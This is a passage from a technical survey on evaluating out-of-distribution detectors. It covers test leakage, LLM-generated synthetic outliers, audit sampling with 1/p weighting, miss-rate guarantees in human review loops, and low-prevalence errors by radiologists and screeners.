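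Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, trained networks to separate normal data from known anomalies and random points spread evenly over the input space. The AUPR was always high, and usually perfect, on validation data with the same two kinds of anomaly. But it could be low on kinds of anomaly absent from training, particularly for a collection of harmful texts.

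### How test outliers leak into training

A test leaks when the detector's builder uses information about the test outliers that they would not have about real ones. The detector then performs better on the test than it will in use.

| Leak | Example | What the test then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared generator | One diffusion model makes both training and test outliers | Recognition of that model's output |
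| Generation artefacts | Inpainting leaves a faint blur around every added object | Recognition of the blur |
| Prompts written with the test set in mind | The prompt asks for film reviews because the test set contains them | Detection of a type the builder already knew about |
| Settings tuned on test outliers | The builder stops training when the test score peaks | The best result among many attempts |

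A detector can get a perfect score just by recognising artefacts in the test outliers. The classifier that memorised the noise pattern in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment would probably have passed a test on other images with the same noise.

Whether a prompt leaks information depends on what the builder knows. A hospital that expects Alzheimer's scans can reasonably generate some, but the test result then applies only to Alzheimer's. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that gives a language model the name of each OOD class and asks for examples. The method needs no real outliers, but few builders could name every class of outlier in advance.

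### Tuning on the test outliers

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced an early scoring method called ODIN, split an OOD dataset into one part for choosing settings and another for testing. The split stops a detector from doing well on the test by memorising individual images. But both parts come from the same source, so the detector can still do well by learning what is peculiar to that source.

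In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much a detector's performance depends on fitting it to the same OOD dataset used to test it. They fitted detectors on half of an OOD dataset and tested them on the other half, then repeated the test with detectors fitted only on other OOD datasets. The table gives the AUROCs, and its first row is a score that requires no fitting.

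| Detector | ImageNet, same OOD dataset | ImageNet, new OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, same OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, new OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear, 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear, all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, fitting on all features appeared to add almost 14 points, but on a new OOD dataset the same method was 6 points worse than fitting nothing. Lee and Kang attribute this more to the type of input than to the number of fitted parameters. The full features show which known classes an image resembles, so a detector can learn which classes one OOD dataset happens to resemble. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did no harm.

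For a linear detector, they derived the loss in separation between ordinary inputs and outliers when the test dataset is new:

loss = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

Δ is the shift from the average features of ordinary inputs to those of the test outliers, scaled by how much the features normally vary. θ is the angle between this shift and the average shift of the datasets used for fitting. If all the datasets shift the features in the same direction, θ is zero and the detector loses no separation. At 60 degrees it loses half. A builder can calculate the angles between the outlier sets they have, but not the angle to the outliers the detector will meet in deployment.

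Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the choice of tuning set could change which detector ranked best. They suggest hiding some of the known classes, retraining the classifier on the rest, and tuning the detector to flag the hidden ones. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, a detector with three settings reached an AUROC of 86.2% when tuned this way, compared with 71.8% when tuned on random noise. The benefit was less consistent for detectors with one setting and on ImageNet.

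Hidden classes come from the same source as the ordinary data, so they mainly test detection of near-OOD inputs. The builder also needs at least two classes left to classify after hiding one, and the brain-scan classifier has only two in total.

### Outliers written by a language model

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, tested whether a language model could write outliers good enough to replace real ones. They used two sets of ordinary data. Civil Comments contains readers' comments from news sites, and a classifier labels each comment toxic or not. From BeaverTails, they took prompts about non-violent unethical behaviour, such as cheating, paired with responses that a classifier labels harmful or not.

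The far-OOD test sets were GSM8K (school maths problems) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks). The near-OOD sets for Civil Comments were film reviews from SST-2 and statements about minority groups from ToxiGen, and those for BeaverTails were prompts and responses from its other harm categories.

Abbas and colleagues used Llama 3 70B Instruct, an open-weight language model, to write the synthetic outliers. For far-OOD examples, they first asked the model for ten maths or programming questions. They then showed it some of these questions and asked for five new ones with solutions, a step they added to make the examples more varied.

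Generating near-OOD texts took one step because the ordinary data could serve as examples in the prompt. For instance, one prompt showed labelled news comments and asked for film reviews with matching labels. Abbas and colleagues then removed invalid, repetitive and unusually long or short texts.

They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, to choose between three labels: the two ordinary classes and "outlier". They trained a separate detector for each test set, usually on about 6,000 examples in total. For comparison, they trained others on real outliers from the same collections as the test sets. These are the miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate:

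| Ordinary data | Test outliers | Softmax confidence, no outliers in training | Trained on synthetic outliers | Trained on real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments | Programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews | 92.3% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | Statements about minorities | 92.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems | 91.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
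| BeaverTails | Programming tasks | 98.6% | 0% | 0% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 93.4% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Synthetic outliers helped in every case, and on far-OOD inputs they worked as well as real ones. But in the last two rows, even the detectors trained on real outliers missed 22.0% and 50.6%, so a more realistic generator would not have solved the problem. The labels may be part of the difficulty, because a BeaverTails prompt can fit several harm categories and some of these "outliers" may also concern unethical behaviour.

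Some misses were also harmless under the error rule. Abbas and colleagues examined 145 ToxiGen statements that a detector had put in an ordinary class, and the detector had correctly judged whether the statement was toxic in 111 cases.

Adding the outlier label sometimes made the classifier worse at its ordinary task. Accuracy on BeaverTails fell from 83.5% to 68.9% when the outliers concerned sexual content, drugs and weapons. Using a separate detector alongside an unchanged classifier avoids this loss. On Civil Comments, the separate detector missed 8.1% of film reviews and 14.5% of statements about minorities, similar to the rates for the three-label version.

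### How closely the prompts matched the tests

Abbas and colleagues printed their prompts, which follow the test sets closely.

| Test set | Contents | Request in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Word problems whose solutions end with "####" and a number | Word problems with a subject and numbers, and "####" before the final answer |
| MBPP | Beginners' tasks on programming basics and the standard library | Programming problems at the same level and on the same subjects |
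| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Film reviews |
| ToxiGen | Harmless and subtly toxic statements about 13 minority groups | Statements about a list of minority groups, from harmless to highly toxic, without slurs |
| BeaverTails | Responses in named harm categories | Questions and responses in the same named categories |

The experiments therefore show that a language model can produce useful stand-ins for outliers that someone can describe in detail, but they give little information about outliers no one has described.

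The "####" marker is also a possible artefact. The BeaverTails detectors read solutions as well as questions, so they could have identified most maths problems by the marker alone. The marker can't explain every result, because the Civil Comments detectors read only the questions and also missed no maths problems. Similarly, ToxiGen's statements are machine-written, so a detector could catch some of them by distinguishing machine-written text from readers' comments.

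Abbas and colleagues ran one test on a type of outlier absent from training. A detector trained on synthetic versions of ToxiGen and GSM8K missed none of MBPP's programming tasks. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because programming tasks resemble maths problems much more than they resemble news comments. Leaving out ToxiGen and training on the other three types would have been a harder test.

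### Why the headline figure depends on the mix

A single miss rate for several types of outlier depends on how common each type is. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of all outliers and the detector misses a share mᵢ of that type, the overall miss rate is Σ wᵢmᵢ. The BeaverTails results give very different totals under different assumptions:

| Assumed mix of outliers | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 90% far-OOD, 10% near-OOD | 6.1% |
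| Equal shares of all four types | 30.5% |
| 10% far-OOD, 90% near-OOD | 55.0% |
| Only discrimination and hate speech | 66.4% |

The first and third rows split the near-OOD share equally between its two types. Each figure comes from a different detector, so the totals only illustrate the effect of the mix. A single detector trained on all four types could do better or worse.

Untested outlier types add more uncertainty. If they make up 20% of outliers and the rest follow the equal mix, the overall miss rate could range from 24%, if the detector catches all the untested outliers, to 44%, if it catches none of them.

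Testing on more examples of the same types does not reduce this uncertainty. The detector missed none of 1,319 maths problems, so its true miss rate on such problems is below 0.23%, with 95% confidence. Testing ten times as many, again with no misses, would lower that limit to 0.02%, but would not measure the miss rate on legal contracts or medical notes.

Testing a detector on more types of outlier gives better evidence of how it will perform in deployment. Suppose a builder could draw types at random from those the system will meet, and the detector handled all of them well. After four types, the builder could be 95% confident only that the detector would fail on fewer than 53% of types. After 20 types, that limit would fall to 14%. In practice, builders test the types they can think of rather than a random sample, so even these limits are too optimistic.

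### Synthetic tests compared with field results

In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (November 2026), Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues compared a standard benchmark with photographs of reusable factory containers. They made synthetic defects by blending textures into pictures of undamaged items, and trained a linear classifier to recognise them. They trained other versions of the classifier on 10% of the real defects. The table gives AUROCs on real defects.

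| Test images | Trained on synthetic defects | Trained with 10% of real defects | Angle between synthetic and real defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark textures | 99.5% | 99.4% | 42° |
| Benchmark objects | 87% | 89% | 65° |
| Factory containers | 70% | 88% | 73° |

The angle compares how synthetic and real defects change an image's features. At 0° both change the features in the same way, and at 90° the changes are unrelated. Results were worse at larger angles, which is consistent with Lee and Kang's formula, but three groups are too few to establish a rule. Used containers also have harmless wear and stains, which probably make real damage harder to recognise.

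A builder who had tested only on the textures would have expected near-perfect detection on the containers. The training method also affected the results. Three methods that use synthetic defects to learn how altered images differ from undamaged ones reached 87% to 90% on the containers without training on any real defects.

A few real examples can improve detection a lot. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 66% on metal nuts, where the model mostly failed to distinguish real defects from normal parts and the generated defects formed a separate cluster. Adding one real example of each defect type raised the AUROC to 84%. The test used the same defect types, so the improvement may not extend to new ones.

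Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared how well detectors generalise to new kinds of synthetic and real text. The detectors were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to monitor its conversations. Checkervarty trained each probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on the other kinds. These are median AUROCs:

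| What the probe looks for | Generated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 98% | 87% |
| Harmful replies | 86% | 75% |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 80% | 59% |

With synthetic data, the probes appeared to handle new kinds of conversation 11 to 21 points better than they did with real data. The prompt's wording also mattered. When it defined instruction-following without describing the test conversations, probes reached an average AUROC of 71% with 590 generated examples, compared with 98% for probes trained on the test distributions.

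### A test procedure

Builders can avoid many of these problems by holding out whole families of outliers, which are groups with a common cause or subject. For the brain-scan classifier, families might include dementias, scans of other organs and scanner faults. The builder trains and tunes the detector without one family, tests it on that family, and repeats this for each of the others. Similar conditions belong in the same family, since training on another dementia would make the test on Alzheimer's too easy.

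This test can show that a detector fails on outlier types it has not seen, but a good result applies only to the families tested. Checkervarty's results suggest that the detector will also look better than it is if all the families are synthetic.

Next, the builder should test on outliers from a second generator, preferably of a different kind, with prompts written by someone who has not seen the first set. If the miss rate rises sharply, the detector may have relied on traces of the first generator. If it doesn't, such reliance is less likely, but two generators can leave the same traces and omit the same outliers. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) suggests that outliers for testing need to be more realistic than those for training.

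The builder can check for artefacts more directly by generating ordinary inputs. If the detector flags synthetic healthy scans much more often than real ones, it is partly responding to the generator's artefacts. The cars that SynOE-OD's inpainting regenerated by accident would also suit this test.

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, used a generator to search for plausible outliers that a detector confidently accepts. Such a search can show that a detector has a weakness, but not how often real inputs will expose it.

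The builder should report the miss rate for each family and highlight the worst. No mix of the tested families can have a higher overall miss rate than the worst family, so the builder does not need to guess the mix. An untested family could still be worse. Small samples also exaggerate the worst result. If a detector misses 10% of every family and the builder tests 20 families with 50 examples each, the worst measured rate will typically be about 18%. Testing more examples per family would reduce this exaggeration.

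Published rankings are a poor substitute for these tests. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven detectors on 17 sets of ordinary images. Each detector missed about 89% or more of the outliers for at least one of these sets. The best detector changed with the ordinary data and the underlying model, so a builder should repeat the tests after changing either.

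The builder must also test shifts that the written rule treats as harmless, such as slightly brighter scans, by measuring the classifier's accuracy on them and the share that the detector flags. This can expose a detector that catches outliers by rejecting everything unfamiliar, but artificial changes may not predict the effect of real ones. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used 29 datasets to test ten methods of predicting a model's performance under shift. The methods worked for some shifts, such as synthetic corruptions, but not for all complex real-world ones.

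Finally, the builder can run the detector on live inputs without acting on its output. Radiologists keep reading every scan while the system records its scores. The scores show how many inputs the detector would flag, and so how much work it would create for reviewers. The live inputs can also be used for later training. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that deployment samples improved probes trained on synthetic data, and that the synthetic data still helped when 256 deployment samples were available.

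The share of live inputs flagged can't reveal the miss rate, however. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share flagged = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f

Suppose the detector flags 6% of live inputs and its false-alarm rate is 5%. It could be that about 1% of the inputs are OOD and the detector catches all of them, or that 20% are OOD and it misses 90% of them. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine a random sample of the inputs the detector accepted.

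## Sending flagged inputs to reviewers

A deployed detector can be part of a review loop, in which people label some of its inputs. A reviewer's answer on a flagged input replaces the classifier's. Reviewers usually don't check the classifier's answers on accepted inputs. The system stores each reviewer's label and can use it to adjust the detector's threshold before the next input arrives.

In *Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human-in-the-Loop*, Lin, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2022) tested a simple system that adjusted its threshold using reviewers' labels. It lowered the threshold to flag more inputs when a reviewer found a missed OOD input, and raised it after a false alarm. The system requested labels only for inputs that scored near the threshold, which made up 13% to 50% of the stream, depending on which OOD score was used. On average, it made no more errors than a system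 that had a label for every input.

This rule doesn't keep the miss rate below a chosen limit. It moves the threshold by about the same amount after a miss as after a false alarm, so the threshold settles roughly where the two errors are equal in number. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% produces about as many errors as a miss rate of 50%, because ordinary inputs outnumber OOD inputs 99 to 1.

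Some detectors adapt without any labels, for example by adding the inputs with the highest OOD scores to a store of OOD examples. Balachandran (2026) found in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this can make them much worse. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were ordinary inputs. The average AUROC was 16 points lower than for the same detector without adaptation. Each wrong entry raises the scores of similar ordinary inputs, which leads to more wrong entries.

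Balachandran designed a safeguard against this, but also proved a limit on what any method can do without labels. A run of strange inputs could come from a harmless change in the ordinary data or from a new kind of outlier, and the unlabelled inputs can be identical in both cases. If 5% of inputs are OOD, a method that must keep false alarms at 10% or less despite harmless changes can catch at most 69% of the OOD inputs in the worst case. A reviewer can often tell the two cases apart by looking at the inputs.

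### Why flagged inputs hide the misses

If reviewers see only flagged inputs, their labels can't be used to count the outliers the detector missed. A radiologist might confirm 60 flagged Alzheimer's scans, but those 60 labels would be the same whether the detector missed no other Alzheimer's scans or 600.

Statisticians call such labels selective. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge only learns whether defendants reoffend if they are released.

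Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels from the selected items alone can't establish any useful limit on how much the selection missed, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

Checking only flagged items can make a system look accurate even when it misses most of what it should find. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to pick out remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings. The model appeared to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the other jobs, and most of those turned out to be remote after all. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The missed jobs also paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught, because it tended to miss a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and long postings were often for better-paid jobs. A builder therefore can't assume that missed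 OOD inputs resemble the ones reviewers have seen.

### Weighting an audit sample by 1/p

The remedy is an audit sample, a random share p of the accepted inputs that also goes to reviewers. With a 20% audit, each OOD input found this way represents five accepted ones on average, so it gets a weight of 1/p = 5. The estimated miss rate at a threshold λ is

m̂(λ) = Σ wᵤ · 1[S(xᵤ) < λ] / Σ wᵤ

Both sums run over the inputs that reviewers have confirmed as OOD. The term 1[S(xᵤ) < λ] is 1 if the threshold λ would accept the input xᵤ, and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵤ is 1 if the detector flagged the input when it arrived, and 1/p if the input reached a reviewer through the audit.

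The weights work because an accepted OOD input adds 1/p to the total with probability p and otherwise adds nothing. It therefore adds 1 on average, the same as a flagged OOD input.

Suppose 100 OOD inputs arrive in a day and the detector flags 60. If reviewers audit 20% of the unflagged inputs, they will find about 8 of the 40 misses. Weighting each of those misses by 5 gives an estimated miss rate of 8 × 5 / (60 + 8 × 5) = 40%, which is correct. Without the weights, the estimate would be 8/68, or 12%.

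The same labels can be used to estimate the miss rate at another threshold. If a lower threshold would have flagged six of the eight audited OOD inputs, the estimate falls to 2 × 5 / 100 = 10%.

This formula comes from Yamada and colleagues. An earlier version by Vishwakarma and colleagues divides by the number of OOD inputs instead of the sum of the weights. A builder can't know that number because it includes OOD inputs nobody labelled, and dividing by only the 68 confirmed ones would give a miss rate of 59%. Dividing by the sum of the weights avoids this problem, although the result is only approximately unbiased. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) makes the same choice in a different auditing problem, giving up exact unbiasedness to reduce random variation.

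The estimate can still vary widely. In this example, the audit will usually find 5 to 11 of the 40 misses, so one day's estimate could easily be anywhere from 29% to 48%.

The weights are also wrong if the audit doesn't happen as planned. If reviewers have time for only a random half of a 20% audit, the true p is 10% and each OOD input they find should count ten times. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses a similar correction when feedback can get lost, dividing by the probability that it arrives. Its guarantee weakens as that probability falls. If reviewers skip the difficult cases rather than a random half, no single weight can correct the estimate.

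### What the reviews cost

A hypothetical system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 1% are OOD. Its detector has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 40% miss rate. Each review takes two minutes, and reviewers never make mistakes.

The detector flags 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Reviewers need 18.5 hours to check these 555 items, of which only 11% are OOD. Auditing 20% of the 9,445 inputs that the detector accepts adds 1,889 items and brings the total review time to about 81 hours.

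| Base rate | Flagged items | Share of flagged items that are OOD | Hours without audit | Audited items | OOD inputs found by audit | Hours with audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 506 | 1.2% | 16.9 | 1,899 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 1% | 555 | 10.8% | 18.5 | 1,889 | 8 | 81 |
| 5% | 775 | 38.7% | 25.8 | 1,845 | 40 | 87 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 75.0% | 53.3 | 1,680 | 160 | 109 |

When OOD inputs are rare, their number barely affects reviewers' workload, because almost all flagged items are ordinary. At a base rate of 0.1%, about one in 84 flagged items would be OOD.

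At a base rate of 1%, reviewers spend nearly eight hours on the audit for each OOD input they find, compared with about 19 minutes on the queue. They would probably catch more by reading the 1,889 accepted inputs with the most suspicious scores instead of a random sample, but then they couldn't estimate how many OOD inputs were left. Even with the random audit, the classifier still answers 32 of the 100 OOD inputs.

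A 2% audit would add only 189 items and bring the total to about 25 hours. But reviewers would find less than one OOD input a day in it, each with a weight of 50, so the builder would need roughly ten times as long to get an equally precise estimate.

A low base rate also makes it harder to show that a detector works well. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which 1% of items are relevant and an audit shows that the relevant items the system missed make up at most 0.5% of all items. The system could still be missing half of the relevant items.

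Suppose a builder knows that the base rate is 1% and wants to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, reviewers would have to read about 5,600 randomly chosen accepted inputs and find no OOD inputs among them. At a base rate of 0.1%, they would have to read about 57,000.

### Keeping the miss rate below a limit

Vishwakarma and colleagues use the weighted estimate to adjust the threshold automatically while keeping the score fixed. The builder chooses a limit α on the miss rate, such as 5%. At first the threshold is so low that every input goes to a reviewer. After each new label, the system recalculates m̂(λ) for a list of possible thresholds and adds a safety margin ψ. It then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

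m̂(λ) + ψ ≤ α

The highest safe threshold sends the fewest ordinary inputs to reviewers. If no threshold satisfies the rule, everything still goes to them.

The margin is necessary because the estimate could be too low by chance. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would not be enough, since it is valid for one check and this system checks after every input. The labels also depend on one another, because earlier labels determine the threshold, which determines who sees the next input. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore derived a margin that holds for all the thresholds on the list and, after a minimum number of labels, at all times:

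ψ = √( (3c/N) · [2 ln ln(3cN/2) + ln(2L/δ)] )

Here N is the number of OOD inputs so far, L is the number of possible thresholds, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The factor c is 1 if all the OOD inputs came from the flagged queue. It rises when some come from the audit, because their large weights make the estimate less stable. At a 5% miss rate, c is about 1.2 with a 20% audit and 3.5 with a 2% audit, so the smaller audit needs almost three times as many OOD inputs for the same margin.

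The guarantee assumes that OOD inputs keep coming from the same distribution. The ordinary inputs and the base rate can change without affecting the miss rate at a given threshold, though these changes do affect the reviewers' workload.

In simulations, the method kept the miss rate below the 5% limit, while a version without the margin exceeded it. Getting close to the best threshold took much longer than finding a safe one. With 20% OOD inputs, the system accepted its first input after about 1,800 inputs on average, but needed about 40,000 to bring its true miss rate within one percentage point of the limit.

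### Retraining the score

Moving the threshold can't help much if the score itself separates ordinary and OOD inputs poorly. ASAT, the method of Yamada and colleagues, also uses the reviewers' labels to train a new score:

1. Reviewers label the flagged inputs and the audit sample, as in the fixed-score method.
2. Once reviewers have confirmed enough new OOD inputs, the system trains a small network on the classifier's features. Training minimises the false-alarm rate on stored ordinary data plus 1.5 times the weighted miss rate.
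3. The system finds a safe threshold for the new score, using the same kind of rule as the fixed-score method.
4. It adopts the new score only if that score accepts clearly more of the stored ordinary data than the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old score and updates only the threshold.

Training uses smooth approximations of the two error rates, because error counts change in jumps and provide no useful gradient for improving the network. The safety margin is also wider than in the fixed-score method, because each new score is another chance for the guarantee to fail.

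The main experiments used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, a 5% miss limit, a 20% audit and a stream in which 20% of inputs were OOD. When both methods started with the energy score, the share of ordinary inputs accepted was eventually over 40% higher with ASAT than with the fixed-score method, though Yamada and colleagues don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Both methods kept the miss rate below 5%. An ordinary two-class network trained on reviewers' labels often exceeded that limit, so the separate threshold step seems to matter.

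ASAT accepted fewer inputs than the fixed-score method early on because of its wider margin. Yamada and colleagues measured how the miss limit affects this start in a simulation with 100,000 artificial scores:

| Miss limit | Inputs before the first acceptance | Ordinary inputs accepted at the end | Best possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 49.6% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 87.4% | 89.1% |
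| 10% | 672 | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 209 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

With the 5% limit, reviewers labelled 46,229 of the 100,000 inputs. Reducing the audit from 20% to 5% lowered this only to 36,235, because most of the labelled inputs had been flagged. The base rate of 20% is also much higher than it would be in many deployed systems. At a base rate of 1%, the audit would make up a larger share of the labelled inputs.

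### Whose labels they were

Neither project reports using human reviewers. Both built their image streams from benchmark datasets, and the "human" label was evidently just whether an image came from the ordinary dataset or an OOD one. Yamada and colleagues say they assume expert labels and leave noisy ones to future work. The experiments therefore test the statistics of the review loop but not how well people would perform in it.

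*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer medical system that limits reviews to 5% of all inputs, which would be 500 a day in the workload example. The system requests a diagnosis for scans that score just on the accepted side of an estimated boundary. It then adjusts the scores of later scans according to whether they resemble confirmed ordinary or OOD ones. This raised the average AUROC from 75.5% to 81.9% on four collections of medical images, but the datasets' annotations stood in for physicians in these tests.

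CHILD has a predictable review workload, but it doesn't include a random audit or guarantee a miss rate. If a new disease produces scans that score far inside the accepted region, the system won't send them for diagnosis.

### Labels needed before the first acceptance

The safety margin, ψ, determines how many OOD labels a guarantee requires. At the start, reviewers see every input, so every weight is 1 and c is 1. In the best case, the threshold would have accepted none of the confirmed OOD inputs. The estimated miss rate is then zero, and the system can start accepting inputs once ψ falls to 5%.

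The margin that Yamada and colleagues proved for ASAT is, for the first score,

ψ = √( (3/N) · [2 ln ln(1.5N) + 2 ln(4L/δ)] )

In their experiments they replaced it with a much smaller one:

ψ = 0.65 · √( [ln ln(0.75N) + ln(1/δ)] / N )

With a failure probability of 5% and 1,000 possible thresholds, the proved margin requires about 32,800 confirmed OOD inputs, while the experimental margin requires 821. The table shows how many days a system that receives 10,000 inputs a day would need to reach these counts, and includes the fixed-score method for comparison.

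| Margin | OOD labels needed | Wait at a 1% base rate | Wait at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score, experimental | 477 | 5 days | 48 days |
| ASAT, experimental | 821 | 8 days | 82 days |
| Fixed score, proved | 18,300 | 183 days | 5 years |
| ASAT, proved | 32,800 | 328 days | 9 years |

During this period, reviewers have to read all 10,000 inputs a day, which takes 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour days. With ASAT's experimental margin, the period would require about 2,700 hours of reviewing at a base rate of 1% and 27,000 hours at 0.1%. Synthetic outliers can't shorten the period, because the guarantee applies to the OOD inputs the system actually receives.

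The simulations by Vishwakarma and colleagues confirm that the wait depends on the number of OOD inputs. The first acceptance came after 1,770 inputs when 20% were OOD and after 14,167 when 2.5% were, or about 354 OOD inputs in each case. This is fewer than the 477 in the table because the simulations allowed a 20% probability of failure, which is high for a medical system.

The experimental margins have not been proved to hold. Vishwakarma and colleagues chose the constants by simulating coin tosses and keeping the average failure rate below 5%, which is a weaker test than checking that the margin never fails during a run. After 821 OOD labels, when ASAT's experimental margin reaches 5%, the proved margin is still 31%. The true miss rate may well be below 5% at that point, as it was in the experiments, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

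ASAT's experiments also use labels differently from its proof. The proof requires the system to set each new score's threshold using only labels collected after that score was trained, while the old score stays in use. Each new score would therefore need at least another 32,800 or so OOD inputs, but the experiments initially retrained after every 100 and reused the old labels.

Much of the requirement comes from checking continuously. Suppose a builder fixes the number of OOD inputs to collect in advance and sets the threshold once, just low enough to flag all those inputs. Then 59 randomly collected OOD inputs are enough for 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Collecting them would take less than a day at a base rate of 1% and six days at 0.1%. But the guarantee wouldn't hold if the builder kept adjusting the threshold or if the OOD inputs changed.

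### When the outliers change

Both projects tested what happens when the source of OOD inputs changes after 50,000 inputs. The miss rate stayed below the 5% limit when the new outliers were easier to recognise than the old ones, but when they were harder, it rose above the limit until the system had collected enough new labels.

When the OOD images changed from photographs of places to CIFAR-100, ASAT initially exceeded the limit by more than the fixed-score method did. Yamada and colleagues explain that ASAT's score had specialised in the old outliers. ASAT then recovered quickly and again accepted more ordinary inputs than the fixed-score method. A builder who expects frequent changes might still prefer the fixed score, since each change could bring another period of extra misses with ASAT.

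Both methods can adapt faster by estimating the miss rate from only the most recent OOD labels. In Vishwakarma and colleagues' method, the system also uses these labels to declare a change when m̂ − ψ is above the limit. It can then discard the old labels and send everything to reviewers again. This is the safest response, but in the workload example it would suddenly raise reviewing time from 81 to 333 hours a day.

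A smaller window of recent labels adapts faster but needs a wider margin. With 5,000 OOD labels, a 20% audit and a 5% failure probability, ASAT's experimental margin is about 2.2 percentage points, so the estimated miss rate can't exceed 2.8%. With 15,000 labels, the estimated miss rate can reach 3.7%, which lets the system accept more ordinary inputs. But at 100 OOD inputs a day, even the 5,000-label window takes about 50 days to refresh.

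With either window, a system that used ASAT's proved margin and a 5% limit would send every input to reviewers indefinitely, because the margin is at least 12.7% with 5,000 OOD labels and at least 7.4% with 15,000.

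## How reviewers go wrong

The experiments with review loops treated every label as correct, but human reviewers make systematic mistakes. These depend on how often OOD inputs appear and on what reviewers know about the detector's verdict. Most of the evidence comes from radiology and airport security, where people routinely search for rare targets.

### Missing rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

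*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. It models a reviewer as a detector with a score and a threshold. When targets became rare, people could still tell them from other items about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. This threshold shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no significant difference between professionals and novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small experiments, which can mean that weak results went unpublished.

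Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers because cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

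In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms as one list. Half were from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In ordinary screening, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists recalled 81% and 33%. Nobody had told them how much cancer the list contained, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed. The study's radiologists also lacked the patients' histories, which could have affected their decisions.

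Not every experiment finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was easy. Evans and colleagues also discuss a laboratory study in which rarity did not change radiologists' AUROC. The radiologists could still have shifted their threshold, which AUROC does not measure, and a reanalysis found that their confidence ratings had changed.

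In the workload example for the review loop, about 11% of flagged inputs are OOD, compared with 0.4% of audited ones (8 of 1,889). If radiologists read these as separate queues, they will probably miss a larger share of the OOD inputs in the audit queue than in the flagged queue. Few experiments have tested targets as rare as those in the audit, and most used shares between 2% and 5%.

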